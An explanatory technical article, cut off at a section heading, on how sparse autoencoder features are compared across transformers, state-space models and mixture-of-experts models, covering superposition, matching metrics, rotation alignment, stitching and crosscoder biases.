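# Comparing sparse autoencoder features across transformers, state-space models and mixture-of-experts models

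## What are sparse autoencoder features, and how do the three kinds of model differ?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to break them into parts that a person can interpret, called features. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, and how strongly it activates depends on the text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Most such work has used transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. But there are other ways to build a language model, which raises the question of whether a feature found in one model will also appear in a model with a different design.

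How much of what researchers learn from one model carries over to another depends on whether the models learn the same features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the term "universality" for the hypothesis that, roughly, different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and mechanisms. Their evidence came from image classifiers. They found neurons that detect curves in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, but called the evidence anecdotal. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in language models with different architectures, and expected the models to fall somewhere between identical and totally distinct.

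### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At each token position the model holds a vector, which has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as its input and adds its output back to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel.

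The stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. A feed-forward layer (one of the two parts of a transformer layer, explained below) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

Superposition is one way for a network to cope with this. The network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, and a network can give each feature one of those. The drawback is interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active too. This seldom causes problems if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because few are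 then active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but stored more, with some overlap, when they were rarely active. The data were synthetic, and superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

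It would explain why single neurons are poor units of analysis. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several concepts like this are called polysemantic, while those that respond to only one are called monosemantic.

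Superposition isn't the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which eliminates superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that one perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. This implies that a sparse architecture, such as a mixture-of-experts model, doesn't guarantee neurons that each have a single meaning.

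### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders set the neurons aside and learn the directions themselves. The input is the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token, with $D$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $F$ feature activations, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

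where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the input as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ measures how strongly the feature is active on this token. The full set of $F$ features is the dictionary. Recovering $F$ numbers from a much shorter vector would normally be hopeless. It becomes possible only because nearly all of the $F$ numbers are zero, and the training loss is what makes them zero:

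$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\| \,\right]$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is an L1 penalty, which grows with each feature's activation and so favors using few features. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty merely by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder trades for sparsity.

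The L1 penalty shrinks all activations toward zero, even those of features that are present, and it controls the number of active features only indirectly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced it with a method called TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is reconstruction error alone. A newer variant, BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, applies the cut across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more than $k$ active features if simpler tokens have fewer.

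This choice matters more than usual when comparing two models. Fixing $k$ gives both dictionaries the same number of active features per token. With the same $\lambda$, those numbers can differ because its effect depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between models unless researchers normalize it.

A dictionary captures only part of a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. But when they replaced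 GPT-4's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the quality of its predictions fell to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Any comparison of dictionaries therefore covers only the features that both training runs found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rare features their dictionaries missed might be the ones that behave differently across models.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept chosen in advance or steering a model toward one. After those results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its effort away from sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues argue that the method is still good at finding concepts that nobody had specified. Comparing two models mostly involves finding such concepts, so the negative results probably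 matter less here than for other uses. They are still a reason to treat a feature as a useful description of a model's activations rather than as one of the model's true parts, a question on which Bricken and colleagues chose to stay agnostic.

### How each architecture processes a token

A layer in an ordinary transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for the current token it scores every token so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up vectors computed from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. In terms of the residual stream $r$ at layer $l$,

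$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attention}} + \Delta r_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

A transformer is dense if every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. For attention, the model keeps vectors for the entire context rather than a compressed summary, so each new token takes more computation than the one before.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, removed attention to avoid that cost. Mamba is a state-space model: it carries past context in a state of fixed size. A Mamba block projects the residual stream into two branches. One branch passes through a short convolution, which blends the current token with the few just before it, and the result $x_t$ then updates the state. Leaving out some detail, the update for one channel is

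$$h_t = a_t\, h_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t\, h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state after token $t$ and $y_t$ is what the block reads out of it. The other branch acts as a gate that scales $y_t$ up or down, number by number. The block then projects the product and adds it to the residual stream.

*From Markov to Laplace* (2025), which analyzes the successor model Mamba-2, describes $a_t$ as a decay factor between 0 and 1. The block keeps almost all of the old state when $a_t$ is near 1 and erases it when $a_t$ is near 0. Earlier state-space models used the same constants at every step, so they couldn't keep one word and discard another based on content. In Mamba, $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ all depend on the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. Their 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers twice its size, so comparing it with transformers means comparing two capable kinds of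 model. Mamba's weakness is that its state has to hold everything the model will later need from the text.

Mamba also has no separate feed-forward layer. Each block both mixes information between tokens and processes each token, which is why the Mamba model that Wang and colleagues studied has 24 layers, while Pythia-160M, an open transformer of similar size, has 12.

RWKV is another recurrent design, and it stays closer to the transformer's layout. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, built it from blocks with two halves, time-mixing and channel-mixing. Both halves start by blending each token's vector with the previous token's. Time-mixing then takes a weighted average over the past, in which an earlier token $i$ has the weight

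$$e^{\,k_i - (t-1-i)\,w}$$

with a separate weight for the current token. The number $k_i$ depends on what token $i$ was, so some tokens enter the average more heavily than others. The rate of decay $w$ is a learned constant for each channel, so in this version forgetting depends on distance, whereas in Mamba it depends on content too. The average needs only two running sums, so memory doesn't grow with the text. Gu and Dao classify the mechanism as a ratio of two state-space models. Channel-mixing does roughly the job of a feed-forward layer, and *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) likewise compares time-mixing to self-attention.

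Mixture-of-experts models leave attention alone and split up the feed-forward layer. As Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set it out, the layer contains $N$ experts, each a feed-forward network in its own right. A small network called the router scores all the experts for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. The output is a weighted sum of what the experts produce:

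$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

The weight $g_i$ comes from the router's score and is zero for every expert that the router didn't pick, so the model doesn't run those experts. The fraction of experts in use varies widely, from a quarter in Mixtral-8x7B to about 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The design is attractive because it offers a large model's performance with a small model's compute. Herbst and colleagues describe it as the dominant choice for scaling language models.

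| | Moves information between tokens | Processes each token | Memory of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | Attention | One feed-forward layer, used in full | Grows with the text |
| Mixture-of-experts transformer | Attention | A few experts picked by the router | Grows with the text |
| Mamba | Short convolution and gated state | The same block | Fixed size |
| RWKV | Blend with previous token, decaying average | Channel-mixing | Fixed size |

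Mamba and RWKV replace a dense transformer's attention, while a mixture-of-experts model keeps attention and changes the feed-forward layer. If Mamba turned out to share most of a transformer's features, that would be evidence that the features don't depend on attention, but it would be little help in judging whether they survive the division of a feed-forward layer into experts. Likewise, finding the same features in a mixture-of-experts model would be little help in judging whether they depend on attention. The two changes should also affect features differently. A fixed-size state should matter most for features that rely on exact recall of distant text, while routing could change how concepts are packed into neurons, because each expert processes only part of the data. A model can also combine both changes, in which case neither comparison alone would cover it.

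### Why comparisons use the residual stream

Researchers used to compare networks by matching their neurons, but this method fails across architectures. A neuron in a feed-forward layer is a meaningful unit because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Mamba has no feed-forward layer. It has units that pass through a nonlinear function, but they serve a different purpose, and Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they tried to match them with a transformer's neurons. Mixture-of-experts models have feed-forward neurons, but a neuron is used for a token only when the router picks its expert.

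In all four designs, every block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. An autoencoder trained on that vector has the same form whatever the blocks contain. The stream is also narrower than the feed-forward layer, so training takes less compute, and Templeton and colleagues expected using the stream to help with features spread over several layers.

Matching the residual stream's raw coordinates across models would fail. In theory, one could rotate the whole stream and every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behavior, so no single coordinate should have a particular meaning. In practice, the coordinates aren't quite arbitrary, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, the standard training algorithm. But there is still no reason for the seventh coordinate in one model to correspond to the seventh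 in another.

The residual stream contains what each block has added but not how the block computed it, and Mamba's state enters the stream only through the gated readout. Two models could therefore have the same features but compute them differently. The directions in their dictionaries cannot be compared directly, because they belong to unrelated vector spaces. The two models can receive the same input, however, so a comparison has to start from the text on which each feature fires.

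## How are features from two different models matched?

The simplest way to match features is to run both models on the same text, record how strongly each feature fires on each token, and look for pairs that fire together. Researchers can also compare the geometry of the two dictionaries, learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, or train one dictionary on both models at once. These methods test for slightly different kinds of similarity, and each involves choices that can raise or lower the measured agreement.

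### Matching features by when they fire

Let $u_i(t)$ be the activation of feature $i$ in model A on token $t$, and $v_j(t)$ the activation of feature $j$ in model B on the same token. The Pearson correlation between the two features is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \left(u_i(t)-\bar u_i\right)\left(v_j(t)-\bar v_j\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \left(u_i(t)-\bar u_i\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \left(v_j(t)-\bar v_j\right)^2}}$$

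where the bars denote averages over all tokens. The maximum pairwise correlation of feature $i$ is its highest correlation with any feature in model B:

$$\rho_i^{A \to B} = \max_j \, r_{ij}$$

Wang and colleagues used this measure to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba on 1 million tokens of web text. Correlation is useful here because it ignores the overall scale of the activations, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to meaning.

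Jaccard similarity ignores strength entirely. If $T_i$ is the set of tokens on which feature $i$ fires, then

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

The two measures can disagree badly. Take a sentence of ten tokens, with one invented feature from model A and two from model B:

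| | The | storm | flooded | Paris | , | Lyon | and | Nice | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A1 and B1 fire on the same three tokens, the French cities, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/3 = 1. But A1 is strongest on Paris and B1 on Nice. Both have an average activation of 0.7, so the numerator of the correlation is (5×1 + 1×1 + 1×5) − 10×0.7×0.7 = 6.1. The denominator is 27 − 4.9 = 22.1, so the correlation is only 6.1/22.1 ≈ 0.28.

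B2 fires as strongly as A1 on each of the three cities but also fires weakly on four other words. Its Jaccard similarity with A1 is 3/7, or 0.43, and its correlation is 0.99. So A1's best match is B1 by Jaccard similarity and B2 by correlation. Correlation finds the better match if B2's weak activations are noise, but Jaccard similarity does if A1 and B1 both detect French cities and happen to respond most strongly to different ones.

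Features that represent the same theme in two models often seem to correlate only moderately. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly simple features that fire on individual tokens. Pairs for more complex themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, which they attribute to the two features agreeing on the theme but firing with different strengths on particular examples. A lower correlation is therefore weak evidence that two features mean different things.

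Jaccard similarity has a different problem, which is that it depends on how often features fire. Suppose that one feature fires on 40% of tokens and another fires on every token. Both fire on 40% of tokens and at least one fires on 100%, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.40, whatever either feature means. More generally, two unrelated features that fire independently on fractions $p$ and $q$ of tokens have an expected Jaccard similarity of about

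$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

If two features fire independently, their expected Jaccard similarity is 0.25 when both fire on 40% of tokens, and about 0.0005 when both fire on one token in a thousand. A similarity of 0.25 would therefore be strong evidence that two rare features match, but no evidence that two dense ones do. This matters if one architecture has denser features than the other.

Correlation subtracts each feature's average activation, so unrelated features should score near zero however often they fire. It is undefined for a feature that fires at exactly the same strength on every token, because the denominator is zero. It is also less reliable for very rare features. Two features that each fire once in a million tokens, on the same token, have a correlation of 1 because of a single coincidence.

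### Choices that change the result

The maximum in $\rho_i^{A \to B}$ can give several features in model A the same partner in model B. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) excludes such many-to-one pairs from its main results. The alternative is to allow each feature only one partner. The research group EleutherAI did this when comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. If one dictionary has 10,000 features and the other has 40,000, this stricter method leaves at least 30,000 features in the larger dictionary without a partner, even if every one of them closely resembles a feature in the smaller one.

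The direction of the search also matters, because searching in only one direction can miss every feature that is new in the other model. If model B has all of model A's features plus many of its own, searching from A to B would find a match for everything, and only searching from B to A would reveal the extra features. Wang and colleagues searched mainly from Pythia to Mamba but also give results for the reverse direction.

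A larger pool of candidates also raises the best score. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features at every layer, so each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidates across Mamba's 24 layers. A comparison with a second Pythia, trained from another seed, had half as many candidates because Pythia has half as many layers. The larger pool favors Mamba, though probably by less than a factor of two suggests, because a feature that persists in the residual stream will often have near-copies in the dictionaries of neighboring layers.

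Dictionary size also affects matching, because larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. If model B's dictionary in the example above had separate features for Paris, Lyon and Nice, each firing on one token, each would have a Jaccard similarity of 1/3 with A1. The correlations with A1 would be 0.96 for the Paris feature and 0.07 for each of the other two. Model B would carry the same information about French cities, but most of these features would look unmatched. Even two copies of the same model could appear to differ if their dictionaries were different sizes.

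All of this requires the two models to split text into the same tokens. Pythia and the Mamba model do, and Lan and colleagues compared only pairs of models with a common tokenizer. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, whose tokenizers differ, by aligning windows of tokens that decode to the same string.

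For example, one model may have a single token for "1989" while the other has "198" followed by "9". The algorithm compares "1989" with "198" and, because they differ, extends the window with the shorter text. The second window then contains "198" and "9", which decode to "1989", so the windows match. The algorithm keeps only the activation vector at the last token of each window, which is meant to represent the whole window. It aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen. The failures were mostly chats with unusual characters, such as typographic quotation marks. Because the method discards the other vectors in each window, the comparison could miss a feature that fires only on fragments of words.

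### Why decoder directions have to be aligned first

Some features can be matched without text by comparing their decoder directions, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. This works for two dictionaries trained on the same model, because their directions lie in the same space. It also works fairly well for a model and its fine-tuned version.

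Matching features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors fails for models trained independently, because their residual streams can differ by an arbitrary rotation. A rotation $R$ turns each decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$ into $R\mathbf{d}$, so the cosine similarity between a feature in model A and its exact counterpart in model B could take any value. A random rotation would make it close to zero, typically within about 0.04 in 512 dimensions. If the two residual streams have different widths, the cosine isn't defined.

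McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how large the rotation between seeds is. McCann, an independent researcher, also described the study in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The study covers nine copies of Pythia-70m, trained from different seeds, and a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters that learned to match brackets. McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed's activations and applied it to another's. On Pythia, the average explained variance ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across depths. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation.

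McCann then looked for the rotation that best maps one seed's activations onto the other's. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold the two seeds' centered activations, with one row per token, this is

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|X_2\, O - X_1\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution: if the singular value decomposition of $X_2^\top X_1$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$. After the rotation, the explained variance on Pythia rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix, $\|R - I\|_F$, was 31.99, against a prediction of $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$ for a random rotation, and their eigenvalues also had the distribution expected of random rotations.

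These numbers fit the theory that seeds use unrelated coordinates, but they are weaker evidence that the seeds have the same features. On the toy model, McCann found that the autoencoder could also rebuild random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that only lines up the covariances could therefore produce most of the recovery. A more direct test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both seeds. On Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on depth, which is a large improvement but far from a full match.

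One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with the rest. With a separate autoencoder for each seed, the best matches between decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders don't. But decoder vectors are in the same space as the activations, so if a random rotation separates the activations, it should separate the decoder vectors too. With about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions, the best match should then have a cosine similarity below 0.2. The high similarity may have arisen because the autoencoders began training with the same random decoder directions and moved little from them, since the Pythia activations came from only about 65,000 tokens. If so, it isn't evidence about the models.

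The study is also narrow in scope, since it compares seeds of the same architecture and its largest model has 71 million parameters. Its criticism of decoder cosines doesn't apply to most comparisons across architectures. The forum post lists Lan and colleagues among those who rely on such cosines, but they pair features by activation, as Wang and colleagues do.

### Geometry that ignores rotation

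Matching features by their activations doesn't show whether the two models arrange them in similar ways. For example, both models might place the feature for Paris near the one for Lyon and far from the one for semicolons. To test this, Lan and colleagues first pair each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlate most with its own. They then stack the decoder vectors of the paired features into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, so that row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ belong to the same pair, and compare the matrices with measures that rotation doesn't change.

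Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. For each model it computes the distance between every two features,

$$D_{ij}(X) = \|x_i - x_j\|_2$$

and then takes the rank correlation between the entries of $D(X)$ and $D(Y)$. The score is high if the pairs of features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Because it uses only distances within each model, the two spaces can have different widths.

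Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) asks how well a linear transformation can line up the two spaces. It first decomposes each matrix,

$$X = U_X S_X V_X^\top, \qquad Y = U_Y S_Y V_Y^\top$$

and keeps only the $k$ columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ that account for most of the variance. It then searches for weights $a$ and $b$ that maximize the correlation between $U_{X,k}\,a$ and $U_{Y,k}\,b$, finds further pairs of weights in the same way, and averages the resulting correlations. SVCCA is more permissive than RSA because it can stretch the spaces as well as rotate them. It can also produce high scores by chance when there are few features relative to the number of dimensions it keeps.

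To allow for chance, Lan and colleagues shuffle the pairs many times and compute the score for each shuffle. They count a result as significant if fewer than 5% of shuffles score as high. This is a low bar, as it shows only that the pairing carries some information about the geometry.

The choice of pairs also affects the scores. Lan and colleagues discard pairs whose features fire mostly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and keep only those whose features share at least one keyword among their five strongest tokens. They report that removing the punctuation-like pairs raised the scores significantly. Such filtering is reasonable for testing whether matched features have a similar arrangement. But a high score then covers only features that had already passed a test of similarity, and it doesn't measure what share of all the features match.

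### Stitching

A more direct approach is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. This is called stitching, because researchers originally used such maps to plug the early layers of one network into the later layers of another. The map is usually affine, meaning a matrix plus a constant vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = W\mathbf{x}^A + \mathbf{b}$$

Training fits $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ by minimizing the squared error over many pairs of activations from the same text. McCann's rotation is the special case in which $W$ must be orthogonal. There's no reason to expect a pure rotation between different architectures, and a general matrix can connect spaces of different widths.

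The vector $W\mathbf{d}_i^A$ is model A's feature $i$ translated into model B's space. Jiralerspong and Bricken use this translation to test whether a feature is specific to one model. They train one map in each direction, with an added penalty that encourages the two maps to be inverses. They then steer model A by adding the feature's direction to its activations, steer model B with the translated direction, and ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the similarity of the two models' responses from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature scores 5 if its effect doesn't transfer at all.

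The test measures what a feature does to the model's output, which no comparison of firing patterns can do. But a feature can fail the test even if it isn't exclusive to one model. A feature that rarely fires contributes little to the squared error, so the map may be inaccurate in that feature's direction, which would make the feature look exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken also add the constant $\mathbf{b}$ when they translate a feature. A direction is a difference between two activation vectors, so the constant should cancel. Adding it shifts every translated feature by the same vector, which could make transfer look worse than it is.

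### Crosscoders

The methods so far train a dictionary for each model and match the features afterward. A crosscoder learns both at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as an autoencoder that reads from and writes to several layers or several models. For two models, the encoder adds up contributions from both,

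$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^A \cdot \mathbf{x}^A + \mathbf{w}_i^B \cdot \mathbf{x}^B + b_i\right)$$

and each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the same set of feature activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m = \mathbf{b}^m + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^m, \qquad m \in \{A, B\}$$

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right)\right]$$

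A crosscoder avoids the rotation problem because $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ can point anywhere in their own spaces. They count as the same feature because a single activation, $f_i$, scales both. Since the two models share this activation, a crosscoder can't show that a concept fires on slightly different tokens in each model. Some researchers instead give each model its own encoder into a shared dictionary.

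The penalty adds the two decoder norms separately so that a decoder that contributes little shrinks to zero. If a feature has a norm of 1 in model A, giving it a small norm $\varepsilon$ in model B adds $\varepsilon$ to the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|^2}$, the same change would add only about $\varepsilon^2/2$, and almost every feature would keep a nonzero norm in both models.

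Researchers then sort the features by relative decoder norm:

$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, a value near 1 indicates a feature exclusive to model A, and a value near 0 indicates one exclusive to model B. The measure makes sense only if both models' activations are on the same scale. If model A's activations were twice as large, its decoder vectors would tend to be twice as long, and shared features would have values near 0.67.

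There is no standard cut-off. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, count a feature as exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05, so its weaker decoder must have less than about 5% of the stronger one's norm. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, use a different formula:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{dense}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{MoE}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{dense}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{MoE}}\|\right)} + 1\right)$$

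They treat values below 0.3 or above 0.7 as exclusive, so the weaker decoder's norm only has to be less than 60% of the stronger one's. A feature with decoder norms of 1 and 0.5 would be exclusive under this rule but shared under the other study's, so the two studies' counts of exclusive features are not comparable.

### The bias toward shared features

Standard crosscoders favor shared features even when the models differ, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why. Suppose a feature lowers one model's reconstruction error by $g$ and adds $c$ to the sparsity penalty. If the feature is exclusive to that model, its net benefit is $g - c$. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also lowers the error of both models, so its net benefit is $2(g - c)$. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, which is always the case for large models, training gives most of the room to shared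 features. Exclusive features have to fire often to be included, so they tend to be polysemantic.

Experiments on synthetic data support this explanation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial activations from 700 known features, 100 of them exclusive to each model, and trained a crosscoder with 1,024 features. The exclusive features it learned fired more often than the shared ones. The difference disappeared when they used 450 known features and a crosscoder with 4,096 features. In similar synthetic tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

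Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, where a feature looks exclusive to one model although the other has the same information. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that many features that appeared exclusive to the chat model were artifacts of the L1 penalty. The penalty can shrink a useful decoder vector to zero, or the crosscoder can encode a concept redundantly. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely removed both problems. BatchTopK doesn't remove the preference for shared features, because the loss still sums the two models' reconstruction errors, which favors features that help reconstruct both.

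Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose setting aside a small group of features, $S$, as shared from the start. These have the same decoder vector in both models and a lower sparsity penalty, while the remaining features, $F$, follow the usual rule:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_m \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right)\right]$$

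The designated features capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the other features free to represent differences. For a model and its fine-tuned version, designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features and setting $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well.

This design is a poor fit for models trained independently, because giving a feature the same decoder vector in both models assumes that their residual streams use the same coordinates, which the rotation problem rules out. Chaudhari and colleagues applied the design to a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model that they had trained from scratch. The recommended ratio led to poor reconstructions, so they raised it to about 0.7. They had switched to this design because a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared although their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero, which they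 took as a sign that the standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure. It may well do so, but a cosine near zero isn't evidence of it, because truly shared features would also have a cosine near zero if the two models' coordinates were unrelated.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder, doesn't tie any decoder vectors together. It divides the dictionary into three groups before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Model A's activations are rebuilt from $I_A$ and $I_S$ alone, and model B's from $I_B$ and $I_S$:

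$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big\|\mathbf{x}^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\mathbf{x}^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^B\Big\|^2\right] + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives features that have stopped firing. A feature in $I_A$ has no decoder for model B, so training can't turn it into a shared one. On synthetic data, this version recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it also generally labeled more shared concepts as exclusive.

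Jiralerspong and Bricken set the number of exclusive features in advance. In their main experiments, they reserved 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 features for each model, or about 6,550 features, so the crosscoder would have had that many exclusive features for each model even if the models had been identical. They report that most of these features didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. The method can therefore find candidate differences for people to check, but the size of its exclusive groups doesn't measure how much two models have in common. Even a feature that passes every check is exclusive only as a direction, because the other model may still represent the same concept in some other form, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out.

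## How much agreement should be expected without any difference in architecture?

If a study finds matches in Mamba for 60% of a transformer's features, that figure means little without two baselines. The first is the share that would match between two networks with the same architecture, which is well below 100%. The second is the share that would match between two networks that had learned nothing in common, which may be well above zero.

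### Two dictionaries for the same model

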